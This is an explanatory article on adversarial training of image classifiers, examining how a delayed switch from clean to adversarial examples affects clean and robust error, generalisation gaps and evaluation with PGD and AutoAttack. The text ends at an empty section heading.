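# Introducing adversarial examples partway through training: effects on error curves, sensitivity and the generalisation gap

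## How adversarial examples enter training and which errors are measured

An image classifier computes a score for each class from a picture's pixels and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores also depend on the network's weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training. The network processes labelled pictures in small batches, and after each batch an optimiser changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low score. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

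A network trained only on unaltered pictures can be very accurate on new ones and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered by an amount too small to notice. The usual remedy, adversarial training, puts these examples into the training data with their correct labels, and most runs do so from the first step. A network can also train on unaltered data alone for a while (clean training) and start receiving adversarial examples at a later epoch, the switch point. The effect on the network's errors depends on which attack made the examples and how they entered the batches, and many published curves are easy to misread without knowing both. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

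### One-step and multi-step attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, formally define an adversarial example for a picture $x$ that the classifier labels correctly. It is another picture $z$ that the classifier labels differently, that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, and that has every pixel in the permitted range. Work on training usually needs a looser definition, in which an adversarial example is an input changed within a fixed limit so as to raise the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, count the output of any procedure that aims at the worst allowed change, whether or not the network then gets the picture wrong.

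The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For images, it usually applies to each pixel separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8/255, each pixel value can change by at most 8 levels. Some papers write this budget as 8. Other papers limit the overall length of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm), which allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same.

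The cheapest common attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter, and the sign function keeps only the direction. So every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no allowed change could raise it more.

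Tiny changes to individual inputs can have a large effect because they add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each one stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a network trained only on clean data misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits.

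A real network's loss is not a straight line, and an attack that takes several smaller steps can follow its bends. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to its edge. The search commonly begins at a random point inside the budget, and PGD-10 means ten steps. In Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the training attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Seven such steps could carry a pixel 14 levels away, so the projection does real work.

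Each of these steps adds to training time because it needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) found that training one large network on CIFAR-10 for 155 epochs took 2.2 hours with clean data and 14.7 hours with PGD-10. Saving time is the main practical reason to introduce adversarial examples late.

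### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For a given picture, the inner maximization finds the change $\delta$, within the budget, that raises the loss the most. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst loss over pictures and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimization finds the weights that make the average as small as possible. Clean training is the same problem with $\epsilon$ set to zero.

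In practice, PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, and the optimiser then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked picture. Danskin's theorem implies that such a step lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for the networks in use, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but they justify the method by the steady fall in loss on attacked training pictures in their runs. The worst change depends on the current weights, so training has to repeat the attack at every step instead of using adversarial examples made in advance.

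### Replacing the batch or mixing it

One way to introduce adversarial examples is to replace the whole batch with them. Mądry and colleagues do this from the start of training, and Gupta and colleagues do it in every batch after the switch point. From then on, the network trains on no unaltered pictures.

The other way is to mix. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the clean picture and the loss on its FGSM version. Kurakin and colleagues generalised this into a loss with separate controls for the number and the weight of the adversarial examples:

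$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i\in \text{CLEAN}} L(X_i|y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i\in \text{ADV}} L(X_i^{adv}|y_i)\Big)$$

The batch holds $m$ pictures, of which $k$ are adversarial examples. CLEAN and ADV are the lists of clean and attacked pictures in the batch, $X_i$ is a clean picture, $X_i^{adv}$ is an attacked one, and $L(X_i|y_i)$ is the loss on a single picture with correct label $y_i$. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of an attacked picture relative to a clean one. Dividing by the total weight in the batch, $(m-k)+\lambda k$, makes the result a weighted average.

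The settings were $m=32$, $k=16$ and $\lambda=0.3$, so the total weight is 16 + 4.8 = 20.8. Adversarial examples make up half of the batch but only about 23% of the weight. The same formula also covers clean training, where $k=0$, and fully adversarial training, where $k=m$ and $\lambda$ cancels. A switch point is the step at which $k$ jumps from zero to a positive number.

The choice of $k$ matters independently of timing. Kurakin and colleagues varied $k$ on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. The table converts their accuracies into error rates. The attack is a one-step variant of FGSM with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

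| Adversarial examples in a batch of 32 | Clean error | Error under the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 21.7% | 34.2% |
| 8 | 21.9% | 29.5% |
| 16 | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| 24 | 22.9% | 24.0% |
| 32 | 23.7% | 24.2% |

Raising the adversarial share of the batch above half added almost no robustness and lowered clean accuracy by about a point. The right-hand column greatly overstates the robustness of these networks, because they were tested with the same attack used in training. Still, the table shows that starting late with mixed batches and starting late with full replacement are different experiments, so a difference in their clean error need not be due to the timing of the switch.

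For full replacement, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, write the two stages as one nested expression. With $\text{Train}(\text{objective}, \text{starting weights}, \text{epochs})$ standing for a training run, the final weights are

$$\theta^* = \text{Train}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big],\; \text{Train}\big(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,x,y)],\, \theta_0,\, T_0\big),\; T_1\Big)$$

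The inner run starts from the initial weights $\theta_0$ and trains on clean data for $T_0$ epochs. Adversarial training then starts from the resulting weights and runs for $T_1$ epochs. In this description, only the weights carry over from the first stage to the second.

### Four error curves and two gaps

The optimiser minimises the loss, but most readers want to know the error rate, which is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses "standard error", also called clean error, for the rate on unaltered data and "robust error" for the rate when a PGD attack has altered every input.

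Either error rate can be measured on the training pictures or on held-out test pictures, so a full record of a run has four curves. A generalisation gap is test error minus training error. The clean gap uses the errors on unaltered pictures, and the robust gap uses the errors on attacked ones. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the robust gap as robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, which gives the same number.

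Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 2% | 14% | 12 points |
| Attacked pictures | 20% | 52% | 32 points |

This imaginary network has nearly memorised its clean training set and misclassifies 14% of new clean pictures. Under attack, it misclassifies one training picture in five and 52% of new ones. Robust gaps like this, between training and test error under attack, are common in real runs, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes low robust training error alongside high test error as a persistent problem in the field. The 38-point difference between 14% and 52% measures how much the attack raises test error, not how well the network generalises from training to test data.

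The generalisation gap means little without the training and test errors, because it can shrink without any improvement on new data. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a change of method raises robust training error from 20% to 35% and leaves test error at 52%. The gap falls from 32 points to 17, but only because the network does worse on the training data. Kurakin and colleagues used similar reasoning when they tried to explain why adversarial training slightly raised clean test error on ImageNet, although earlier work on smaller datasets had found that it lowered it. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which limits how closely a network fits the training data. This lowers test error when overfitting is the main problem, but if training error is already high, it can increase training error by more than it reduces the gap, so test error rises.

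### What happens to the training curve at the switch

Training software normally records the loss on the batches used for training. In a late-start run with full replacement, these batches contain clean pictures before the switch point and attacked pictures after it, so the continuous line on the graph plots two different quantities.

Gupta and colleagues plot such a curve for a large network on CIFAR-10. The loss is low until the switch, "shoots up almost vertically" when adversarial examples are introduced, and then falls gradually. The spike reflects the change in training data rather than damage to what the network had learned, since the weights are practically the same on either side of the switch. Robust accuracy on test pictures had been almost 0% throughout the clean phase, so the network was already failing on nearly every attacked picture. The training curve did not show this because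 the loss had not yet included any attacked pictures.

With mixed batches, the jump is smaller because the recorded loss is a weighted average and its clean part continues as before, but it is no easier to interpret. In both cases, the solution is to measure clean and robust error separately on fixed sets of training and test images, using the same attack before and after the switch. This gives four curves, and the recorded training loss can't replace any of them across the switch.

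Even well after the switch, the recorded loss needs careful interpretation because the attack adapts to the weights at every step. A falling curve means that the network is improving against attacks that change as it trains.

### Learning-rate drops and early stopping

Changes in the learning rate also affect the error curves. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and many training schedules cut it sharply at fixed epochs. In the main CIFAR-10 runs of Gupta and colleagues, it began at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epochs 100, 105 and 150. Large updates tend to keep the weights moving around a good solution without settling, so the loss can fall abruptly when the updates become smaller. Mądry and colleagues show such drops in the loss on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures when the learning rate was cut.

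If adversarial examples enter training at epoch 90 and the learning rate drops at epoch 100, either change could cause an improvement at epoch 101. Separating their effects requires a comparison run with the same learning-rate schedule that introduces adversarial examples at a different epoch.

Early stopping means ending training at the epoch with the lowest measured error, or keeping the weights from that epoch. Rice and colleagues describe the proper form, which measures this error on a validation set of images used for neither training nor the final test. Choosing the epoch by its test error makes the reported result look better than it should, because the chosen epoch's test error is low partly by chance.

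The error used to decide when to stop training also matters. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST with adversarial examples, clean validation error became almost flat while adversarial validation error was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to choose the number of epochs. Gupta and colleagues used a rule based on clean data: after the first learning-rate drop, stop once the clean test loss is within 5% of its average over the previous five epochs. The two rules can select quite different epochs from the same run, especially when robust overfitting occurs (robust test error rises while robust training error keeps falling). A late-start run stopped by one rule is therefore not comparable with an ordinary run stopped by another.

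### Why a weak attack understates robust error

In principle, robust error counts every picture for which some allowed change leads to a wrong answer. An attack searches for such a change but can fail to find one that exists, in which case the picture is counted as correctly classified. Measured robust error is therefore a lower bound on the true figure, and weaker attacks give looser bounds.

Measured robust error depends on the attack used. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a clean error of 12.7%. Its robust error was 43.9% with FGSM, 50.0% with PGD-7 and 54.2% with PGD-20, all under the same perturbation budget.

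Training on a one-step attack can make error under that attack a poor guide to error under multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network this way and measured an error of about 26% under the one-step attack at a budget of 16/255, but 98.5% under a multi-step attack with the same budget. When they trained and tested with FGSM, the error was lower on attacked pictures (13.0%) than on clean ones (23.4%). They attribute this to what they call label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and the change is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it.

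PGD can also fail, which Croce and Hein attribute to its fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its predictions.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported,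 and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points. For one CIFAR-10 model, the robust error rose from a reported 33.1% to 73.1%.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard, though it also presents evidence that tests at a single fixed budget are brittle. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) warns that weak or badly configured attacks can substantially overestimate robustness. Running AutoAttack at every epoch takes a lot of compute, and training curves mostly come from PGD with about ten steps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, for instance, uses AutoAttack among its tests of robust accuracy but PGD-10 to measure the robust gap. Using PGD-10 for the gap is reasonable as long as the attack is the same on training and test images. Otherwise, part of the gap comes from the difference between the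 two attacks.

### Measures of sensitivity

An error rate registers only whether the answer was wrong. Sensitivity measures put a number on how strongly the network's scores or its loss respond to a small change in the input:

- The input-gradient norm is the size of $\nabla_x L$, the rate at which the loss can rise as the pixels of a given picture change.
- The Jacobian norm is the size of the table of rates at which each output score changes with each pixel.
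- The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, and a local version considers only inputs close to one picture.
- Curvature is the rate at which the input gradient itself changes as the picture moves.

The gradient norm is directly linked to FGSM. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$, which equals $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ when $\delta$ is the FGSM change. The $L_1$ norm of the gradient therefore estimates how much loss a one-step attack can add per unit of the budget $\epsilon$. This estimate is reliable only if the loss is nearly linear across the whole budget, without high curvature. A large rise in loss also doesn't always cause a misclassification, because that depends on the margin, the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

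## Experiments that delay the start of adversarial training

Researchers can measure the effect of a late start directly by training the same network several times, introducing adversarial examples at a different point each time, and comparing the results. Most such experiments report accuracy, which is 100% minus the error rate.

### Delays of up to 40,000 steps on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran an early test on ImageNet, training an Inception v3 network for about 150,000 steps. They began adding adversarial examples at step 0, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000, and every batch from then on mixed clean and adversarial images. After 70,000 steps, clean accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points between the delays. Longer delays reduced accuracy on adversarial images by up to 4 percentage points when the perturbations were large. A delay of 10,000 steps did no clear harm, and the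 group made it their standard setting because many experiments could then start from the same partly trained network.

Mixed batches probably explain why clean accuracy hardly changed. After the switch, clean images still carried about 77% of the weight in the loss, so the network never stopped training on them. If adversarial examples replace clean images entirely, there is less reason to expect the delay to have so little effect on clean accuracy.

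The lost robustness could come from the late start itself or from the smaller number of adversarial examples, since a delay of 40,000 steps removes 27% of them. The same group also varied the adversarial share of each batch, which changes the number of adversarial examples without changing the switch point. Cutting the share from 16 to 8 in a batch of 32 lowered accuracy by 0.6 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255 (from 73.8% to 73.2%), but by 4.9 points at 16/255. So having fewer adversarial examples hurts mainly at large perturbations, which is where the long delays hurt too. This favours the smaller number of examples as the explanation, but doesn't settle the matter, because halving the share also cuts the weight of adversarial examples in the loss from about 23% to 9%.

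*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) also varied the share of clean data. Its training procedure draws a random perturbation budget for each example, and a budget of zero leaves the picture clean. Doubling the sampling weight on clean pictures raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 points for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and by 0.4 points for a much larger WideResNet. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose by 1.4 points for ResNet-18 and fell by 1.6 points for the WideResNet. The effect on robustness was therefore inconsistent, whereas on ImageNet a larger clean share had clearly reduced robustness at large budgets.

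The ImageNet experiments that delayed adversarial training have limited relevance to modern practice, because Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks and their networks had almost no resistance to multi-step ones. Learning to resist PGD, a multi-step attack, is harder, and the timing of the switch to adversarial training could matter more there.

### Why early adversarial examples looked dispensable

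Gupta and colleagues tested late starts with PGD and full replacement, and called the method delayed adversarial training. They wanted to save time, and began by asking whether the adversarial examples from the first epochs are useful.

Gupta and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD from the first step, then attacked the test images using the network's weights from each earlier epoch. The fully trained network classified images attacked with early weights about as accurately as clean images. The attacks became more damaging as the weights used to make them approached their final values, with a sharp increase at the first learning-rate drop, after which the weights changed little. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that early adversarial examples contribute little to robustness and that fitting them may even do harm.

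This inference is weaker than it looks, because an attack built for one set of weights usually loses strength against another. Another of their own experiments shows by how much. They took a finished network from a delayed run and attacked it with examples built on separately trained copies:

| Network used to build the attack | Accuracy of the attacked network |
|---|---|
| The attacked network itself | 49.7% |
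| A copy with delayed adversarial training | 65.7% |
| A copy with adversarial training from the start | 69.4% |
| A copy with clean training only | 86.7% |

Even attacks from fully trained robust copies did much less damage than a direct attack, and those from a clean-trained copy did almost none (clean accuracy was 87.9%). It's therefore unsurprising that an attack aimed at the network's epoch 5 weights does little damage at epoch 155. The attack was still strong against the network at epoch 5, and the network may have learned a good deal from it. Training without early adversarial examples gives better evidence of their value.

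### Choosing the switch point

In the basic version of delayed training, the experimenter picks the switch point $S$ in advance. Gupta and colleagues also offer an automatic rule. They had noticed that in a purely clean run, the training loss flattens at roughly the epoch from which old attacks begin to trouble the finished network. So the rule watches the clean training loss $L_i$ of each epoch $i$ and switches when it is close to its recent average:

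$$S=\min\Big\{i:\ |L_i-\bar L_i|\le \tfrac{D}{100}\,\bar L_i\Big\},\qquad \bar L_i=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=i-W}^{i-1}L_j$$

Here $W$ is the number of earlier epochs in the average and $D$ is the permitted deviation in per cent. In an invented example, $W=5$ and $D=5$. If the last five losses average 0.258 and the current loss is 0.220, the deviation is about 15%, so clean training continues. Later, with an average of 0.145 and a current loss of 0.140, the deviation is under 4%, so adversarial examples are added at the next epoch. Gupta and colleagues set $W$ and $D$ by trial, so the rule still requires tuning.

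Gupta and colleagues also compared fixed switch points in runs of 155 epochs. The plots in the published version show results for a WideResNet switched to adversarial examples at epoch 55, 65, 75, 85, 102 or 120. After every switch, robust accuracy rose much faster than in the run that used adversarial examples from the start. The four networks that switched before the learning-rate drop at epoch 100 finished ahead of that run. The two that switched after the drop finished with lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

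### Accuracy after a delayed start

In their main results, Gupta and colleagues compare regular and delayed adversarial training under the same learning-rate schedule. "Last epoch" means the end of the full run, and "stopped early" means that the clean test loss determined the stopping point.

| Data, network and stopping point | Robust accuracy, regular | Robust accuracy, delayed | Clean accuracy, regular | Clean accuracy, delayed |
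|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, last epoch | 48.5% | 49.7% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, stopped early | 49.2% | 53.6% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, last epoch | 41.0% | 41.1% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, stopped early | 42.3% | 41.6% | 73.2% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, last epoch | 37.0% | 40.4% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, stopped early | 40.6% | 41.1% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
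| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, last epoch | 15.2% | 15.2% | 44.2% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, last epoch | 14.2% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
| MNIST, two-layer network, last epoch | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The robust figures come from PGD attacks with ten steps on both CIFAR datasets and forty on MNIST.

The gain in robust accuracy from delaying adversarial training depends heavily on when training stops. For ResNet-18, the delayed run was 3.4 points ahead at the last epoch but only 0.5 ahead when both runs stopped early. Early stopping alone raised the regular run's robust accuracy from 37.0% to 40.6%, slightly above the delayed run's accuracy at its last epoch. Most of the 3.4-point gap therefore came from robust overfitting late in the regular run, which early stopping would also have prevented.

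The WideResNet shows the opposite pattern, with a gain of 1.2 points at the last epoch and 4.4 with early stopping. The reported training times imply a switch at about epoch 85, and both early-stopped runs ended at about epoch 115. By then the delayed network had trained on adversarial examples for only about 30 epochs, yet it reached 53.6%. It then lost almost four points by the end of the run, while the regular network lost less than one, so the late start did not protect against robust overfitting here.

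That peak is uncertain because the stopping rule is based on the clean loss and may not stop either run at its best robust accuracy. The regular network may have done better than 49.2% at another epoch.

ResNet-50 gained 0.1 points at the last epoch and lost 0.7 with early stopping, but differences this small mean very little. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, so at an accuracy near 50% the standard error is half a point. Two equally good networks could differ by about 1.4 points because of the choice of test pictures alone, or somewhat less, since both are tested on the same pictures and tend to misclassify the same ones. By that standard, the gains of 3.4 and 4.4 points are real differences between those particular networks, the 1.2-point difference is doubtful, and the rest are ties. Results also vary with the random starting weights. Gupta and colleagues repeated the WideResNet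 comparison with several seeds (numbers that fix this randomness) and plotted similar curves for all of them, but their results table gives a single figure for each setting, without error bars.

The pattern holds under stronger attacks. Under PGD with 100 steps, the WideResNet's gain was 0.9 points at the last epoch and 3.8 with early stopping, ResNet-18's was 3.8 and 0.3, and ResNet-50's was 0.5 and minus 0.9. The strangest result is on MNIST, where the networks trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At a test budget of 0.36, the regular network's accuracy fell to 13.4%, while the delayed network's was 62.2%. The delayed network may be more robust, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples that exist. Gupta and colleagues tested only with PGD, so it is unclear from their results which explanation is right.

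Clean accuracy did not change consistently either. It rose by about a point for the WideResNet and by two or more on CIFAR-100, but fell by about a point for both ResNets on CIFAR-10. Training time fell much more consistently, by 36% to 47% for full runs on the CIFAR sets. A shortened schedule, with the epochs and the switch point roughly halved, still reduced training time by 28%, and robust accuracy was almost two points higher than in an equally shortened regular run. These experiments best support the conclusion that switching at the right moment reduces robustness little, if at all. The evidence that it increases robustness is much weaker and comes mainly from one network.

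### Does a higher training loss show better generalisation?

Gupta and colleagues found that, after the switch to adversarial training, the delayed WideResNet had a higher training loss than the regular one but also higher robust accuracy on test images. They take this as a sign of better generalisation.

In a narrow sense they're right. A network that does worse on attacked training pictures and better on attacked test pictures has a smaller robust gap, by definition. (They plot the training loss rather than the robust training error, so the size of the gap is unknown, but a large difference in loss normally means a difference in error in the same direction.)

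The difference between the two networks may not come from the delay itself, because the delayed network also had less adversarial training. By the last epoch, it had trained on adversarial examples for about 70 epochs and the regular one for 155. A network with less than half as much adversarial training will usually fit the adversarial examples less closely. Once robust overfitting has set in, a looser fit goes together with better test accuracy, whether or not the run began with clean data. For example, the regular ResNet-18, which had no delayed start, had a robust test accuracy 3.6 points higher when stopped early than at the end of training.

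The gap may be smaller because the clean phase gave the network better features to build on, or because the shorter adversarial phase left it less time to memorise. The early-stopped WideResNet is the best evidence for the first explanation, because its gain didn't depend on the regular run's late decline. The early-stopped ResNets don't support it, with a gain of 0.5 points and a loss of 0.7.

### Twenty clean epochs out of a hundred

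In *Ignition Phase*, Wang and colleagues switched to adversarial training much earlier. Their standard recipe used 20 epochs of clean training and then 80 of adversarial training, and they compared it with a baseline of 100 adversarial epochs. They trained against 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and included AutoAttack in their tests.

Robust accuracy rose sharply within one to five epochs of the switch, a period they call the "Magic Phase". A vision transformer, a different kind of network that started from pretrained weights, took about ten. They attribute the speed to the features the network learned in clean training. These features already separate the classes, so adversarial training only has to make them robust, whereas a network that starts from random weights has to learn features and make them robust at the same time. The explanation is plausible and fits the quick rise that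 Gupta and colleagues saw. But the quick rise alone doesn't show how robust the network ends up compared with the regular run, which has had 20 more epochs of adversarial training.

The final figures for ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 appear in four separate comparisons:

| Comparison | Clean accuracy, all adversarial | Clean accuracy, 20 clean epochs first | AutoAttack accuracy, all adversarial | AutoAttack accuracy, 20 clean epochs first |
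|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across training methods | 70.2% | 73.0% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Across datasets | 69.6% | 71.3% | 36.3% | 36.7% |
| Against gradually stronger attacks | 71.0% | 72.4% | 35.7% | 36.6% |
| Across clean shares | 67.5% | 68.4% | not reported | not reported |

Clean accuracy improved in all four cases, by between 0.9 and 2.8 points. AutoAttack accuracy changed by less than a point, and in one case not at all. On the other datasets, it fell by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 points on MNIST.

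The baselines vary widely, though. Nominally the same method, adversarial training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, gave clean accuracies from 67.5% to 71.0%. That 3.5-point spread is larger than any of the four gains, and the lowest network with a clean start is less accurate than three of the four networks without one. Wang and colleagues used several architectures but don't state which they used for each table, and they give neither seeds nor error bars. Each comparison is still fair if the baselines differ because the architectures do, but if they differ by chance, any single gain could be chance too. Improvement in all four comparisons makes pure chance less likely, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

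The baselines are also low. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, report 83.9% clean accuracy and 43.8% under AutoAttack for ordinary PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. That is about 13 points above the best of the four baselines in clean accuracy and more than seven points above in robust accuracy. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues took their ResNets from a standard software library. Those versions are built for ImageNet and shrink the image heavily in the first layers, which loses detail when images are only 32 pixels wide. The ResNet-18 baseline of Gupta and colleagues is also weak, with 73.8% clean accuracy. An improvement over a poorly tuned baseline may only make up for part of the poor tuning, and might not appear in a well-tuned run.

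This applies most to the largest gain in *Ignition Phase*, which came when Wang and colleagues put clean epochs before TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises any change in the network's output under attack. Clean accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.9%, and AutoAttack accuracy from 19.6% to 21.9%. In Zhou and Pei's experiments, however, TRADES reached 48.7% under AutoAttack and did better than ordinary PGD training. The TRADES baseline of 19.6% suggests that something was wrong with the settings, so the gain is hard to interpret.

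Weaker attacks can also make the robust gain look larger than it is. In the comparison across datasets, the clean start raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 3.6 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older method that limits the overall length of the change, but by less than half a point under AutoAttack. The two PGD tests also used different budgets, 8/255 with 20 steps and 10/255 with 100 steps. Accuracy is about nine points lower in the 100-step test, and the extra steps are only part of the reason.

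### The learning rate at the switch

Both groups found that a clean phase can last too long. Gupta and colleagues saw this after the learning-rate drop, which they say makes the weights settle so that the network can no longer adapt to the new data.

A late switch also leaves fewer adversarial epochs, but the WideResNet results suggest that this alone doesn't explain the damage. A switch at epoch 102 still leaves 53 adversarial epochs, and the early-stopped delayed network needed only about 30 to reach its 53.6%. The main difference is the learning rate. A network switched at epoch 85 trains on adversarial images for 15 epochs at the full rate of 0.1, whereas one switched at epoch 102 trains on them for three epochs at 0.01, 45 at 0.001 and five at 0.0001. Small updates are good for fine adjustment, but a network that fails on nearly every adversarial image needs much larger changes.

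Wang and colleagues varied the length of the clean phase from 0 to 60 epochs out of 100. They used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly from its starting value to zero. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from that schedule, assuming it ran once over all 100 epochs. The last column is the sum of the learning rate over the adversarial epochs divided by the sum over the whole run, which gives a rough idea of how far the weights could still move.

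| Clean epochs out of 100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Learning rate at the switch, relative to the start | Share of the summed learning rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 40.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 68.4% | 40.4% | 98% | 80% |
| 20 | 68.4% | 40.2% | 90% | 61% |
| 30 | 68.1% | 40.1% | 79% | 44% |
| 40 | 67.1% | 39.1% | 65% | 30% |
| 50 | 64.0% | 36.8% | 50% | 18% |
| 60 | 62.1% | 35.1% | 35% | 10% |

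Clean and robust accuracy change little with up to 30 clean epochs. With 60, clean accuracy is 5.4 points lower than with no clean epochs, and robust accuracy is 5.1 points lower. The fall in clean accuracy suggests that the switch to adversarial examples disrupted the network, which then had too few epochs left, or too low a learning rate, to recover. If the network had kept what it learned from clean examples and only failed to become robust, more clean epochs should have raised its clean accuracy. The run with 60 clean epochs spent 40% of its epochs on adversarial examples, but those epochs accounted for only a tenth of the summed learning rate.

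The summed learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues switched at epoch 85, with only about 16% of the total left, and this did no harm. But their learning rate was still at its full value at the switch, and the optimisers also differed. Together, the results suggest that a period of large updates after adversarial training starts matters more than the number of epochs that remain.

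*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of *Ignition Phase*, fits this reading. It trained a ResNet-18 on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which the largest class has ten times as many pictures as the smallest. Training used ordinary cross-entropy loss for 40 epochs and then adversarial examples for 60. The paper reports balanced robustness, which is the average of the robust accuracies for each class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Compared with omitting the first phase, the 40 epochs of ordinary training raised clean accuracy by 7.2 points and balanced robustness under AutoAttack by 1.0 point.

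In *Ignition Phase*, 40 clean epochs were already slightly harmful, and Wang and colleagues suggest that long-tailed data need a longer clean phase to learn the basic features of rare classes. That may be so, but the learning-rate schedules also differ. In the TAET runs, the rate stayed at its full value until epoch 75, so a switch at epoch 40 left 35 epochs of large updates. With the cosine schedule, the rate had already fallen by a third at epoch 40 and kept falling. Running both datasets under both schedules would show which difference matters.

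TAET's adversarial phase used a new loss that gives extra weight to classes with high losses. The experiment therefore shows the value of a clean phase before training with that loss, and a clean phase might help ordinary adversarial training less or more. The full method beat its closest competitor by 4.5 points of balanced robustness under AutoAttack, and the clean phase accounts for only about one of those points.

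Gupta and colleagues concluded from their late switches that a network trained to full convergence on clean examples can't then be made robust. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the CIFAR runs never raised the learning rate again at the switch, though the MNIST runs did reset the learning rate and the optimiser. In Zhou and Pei's method, a network that has finished training on clean examples supplies both the starting weights and the target predictions for the adversarial phase. When they removed the starting weights but kept the targets, clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.5% and robust accuracy under PGD from 56.8% to 55.7%. The gain from the clean start is small, but the baseline is much stronger than those in *Ignition Phase*.

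### Clean training first, or less adversarial training?

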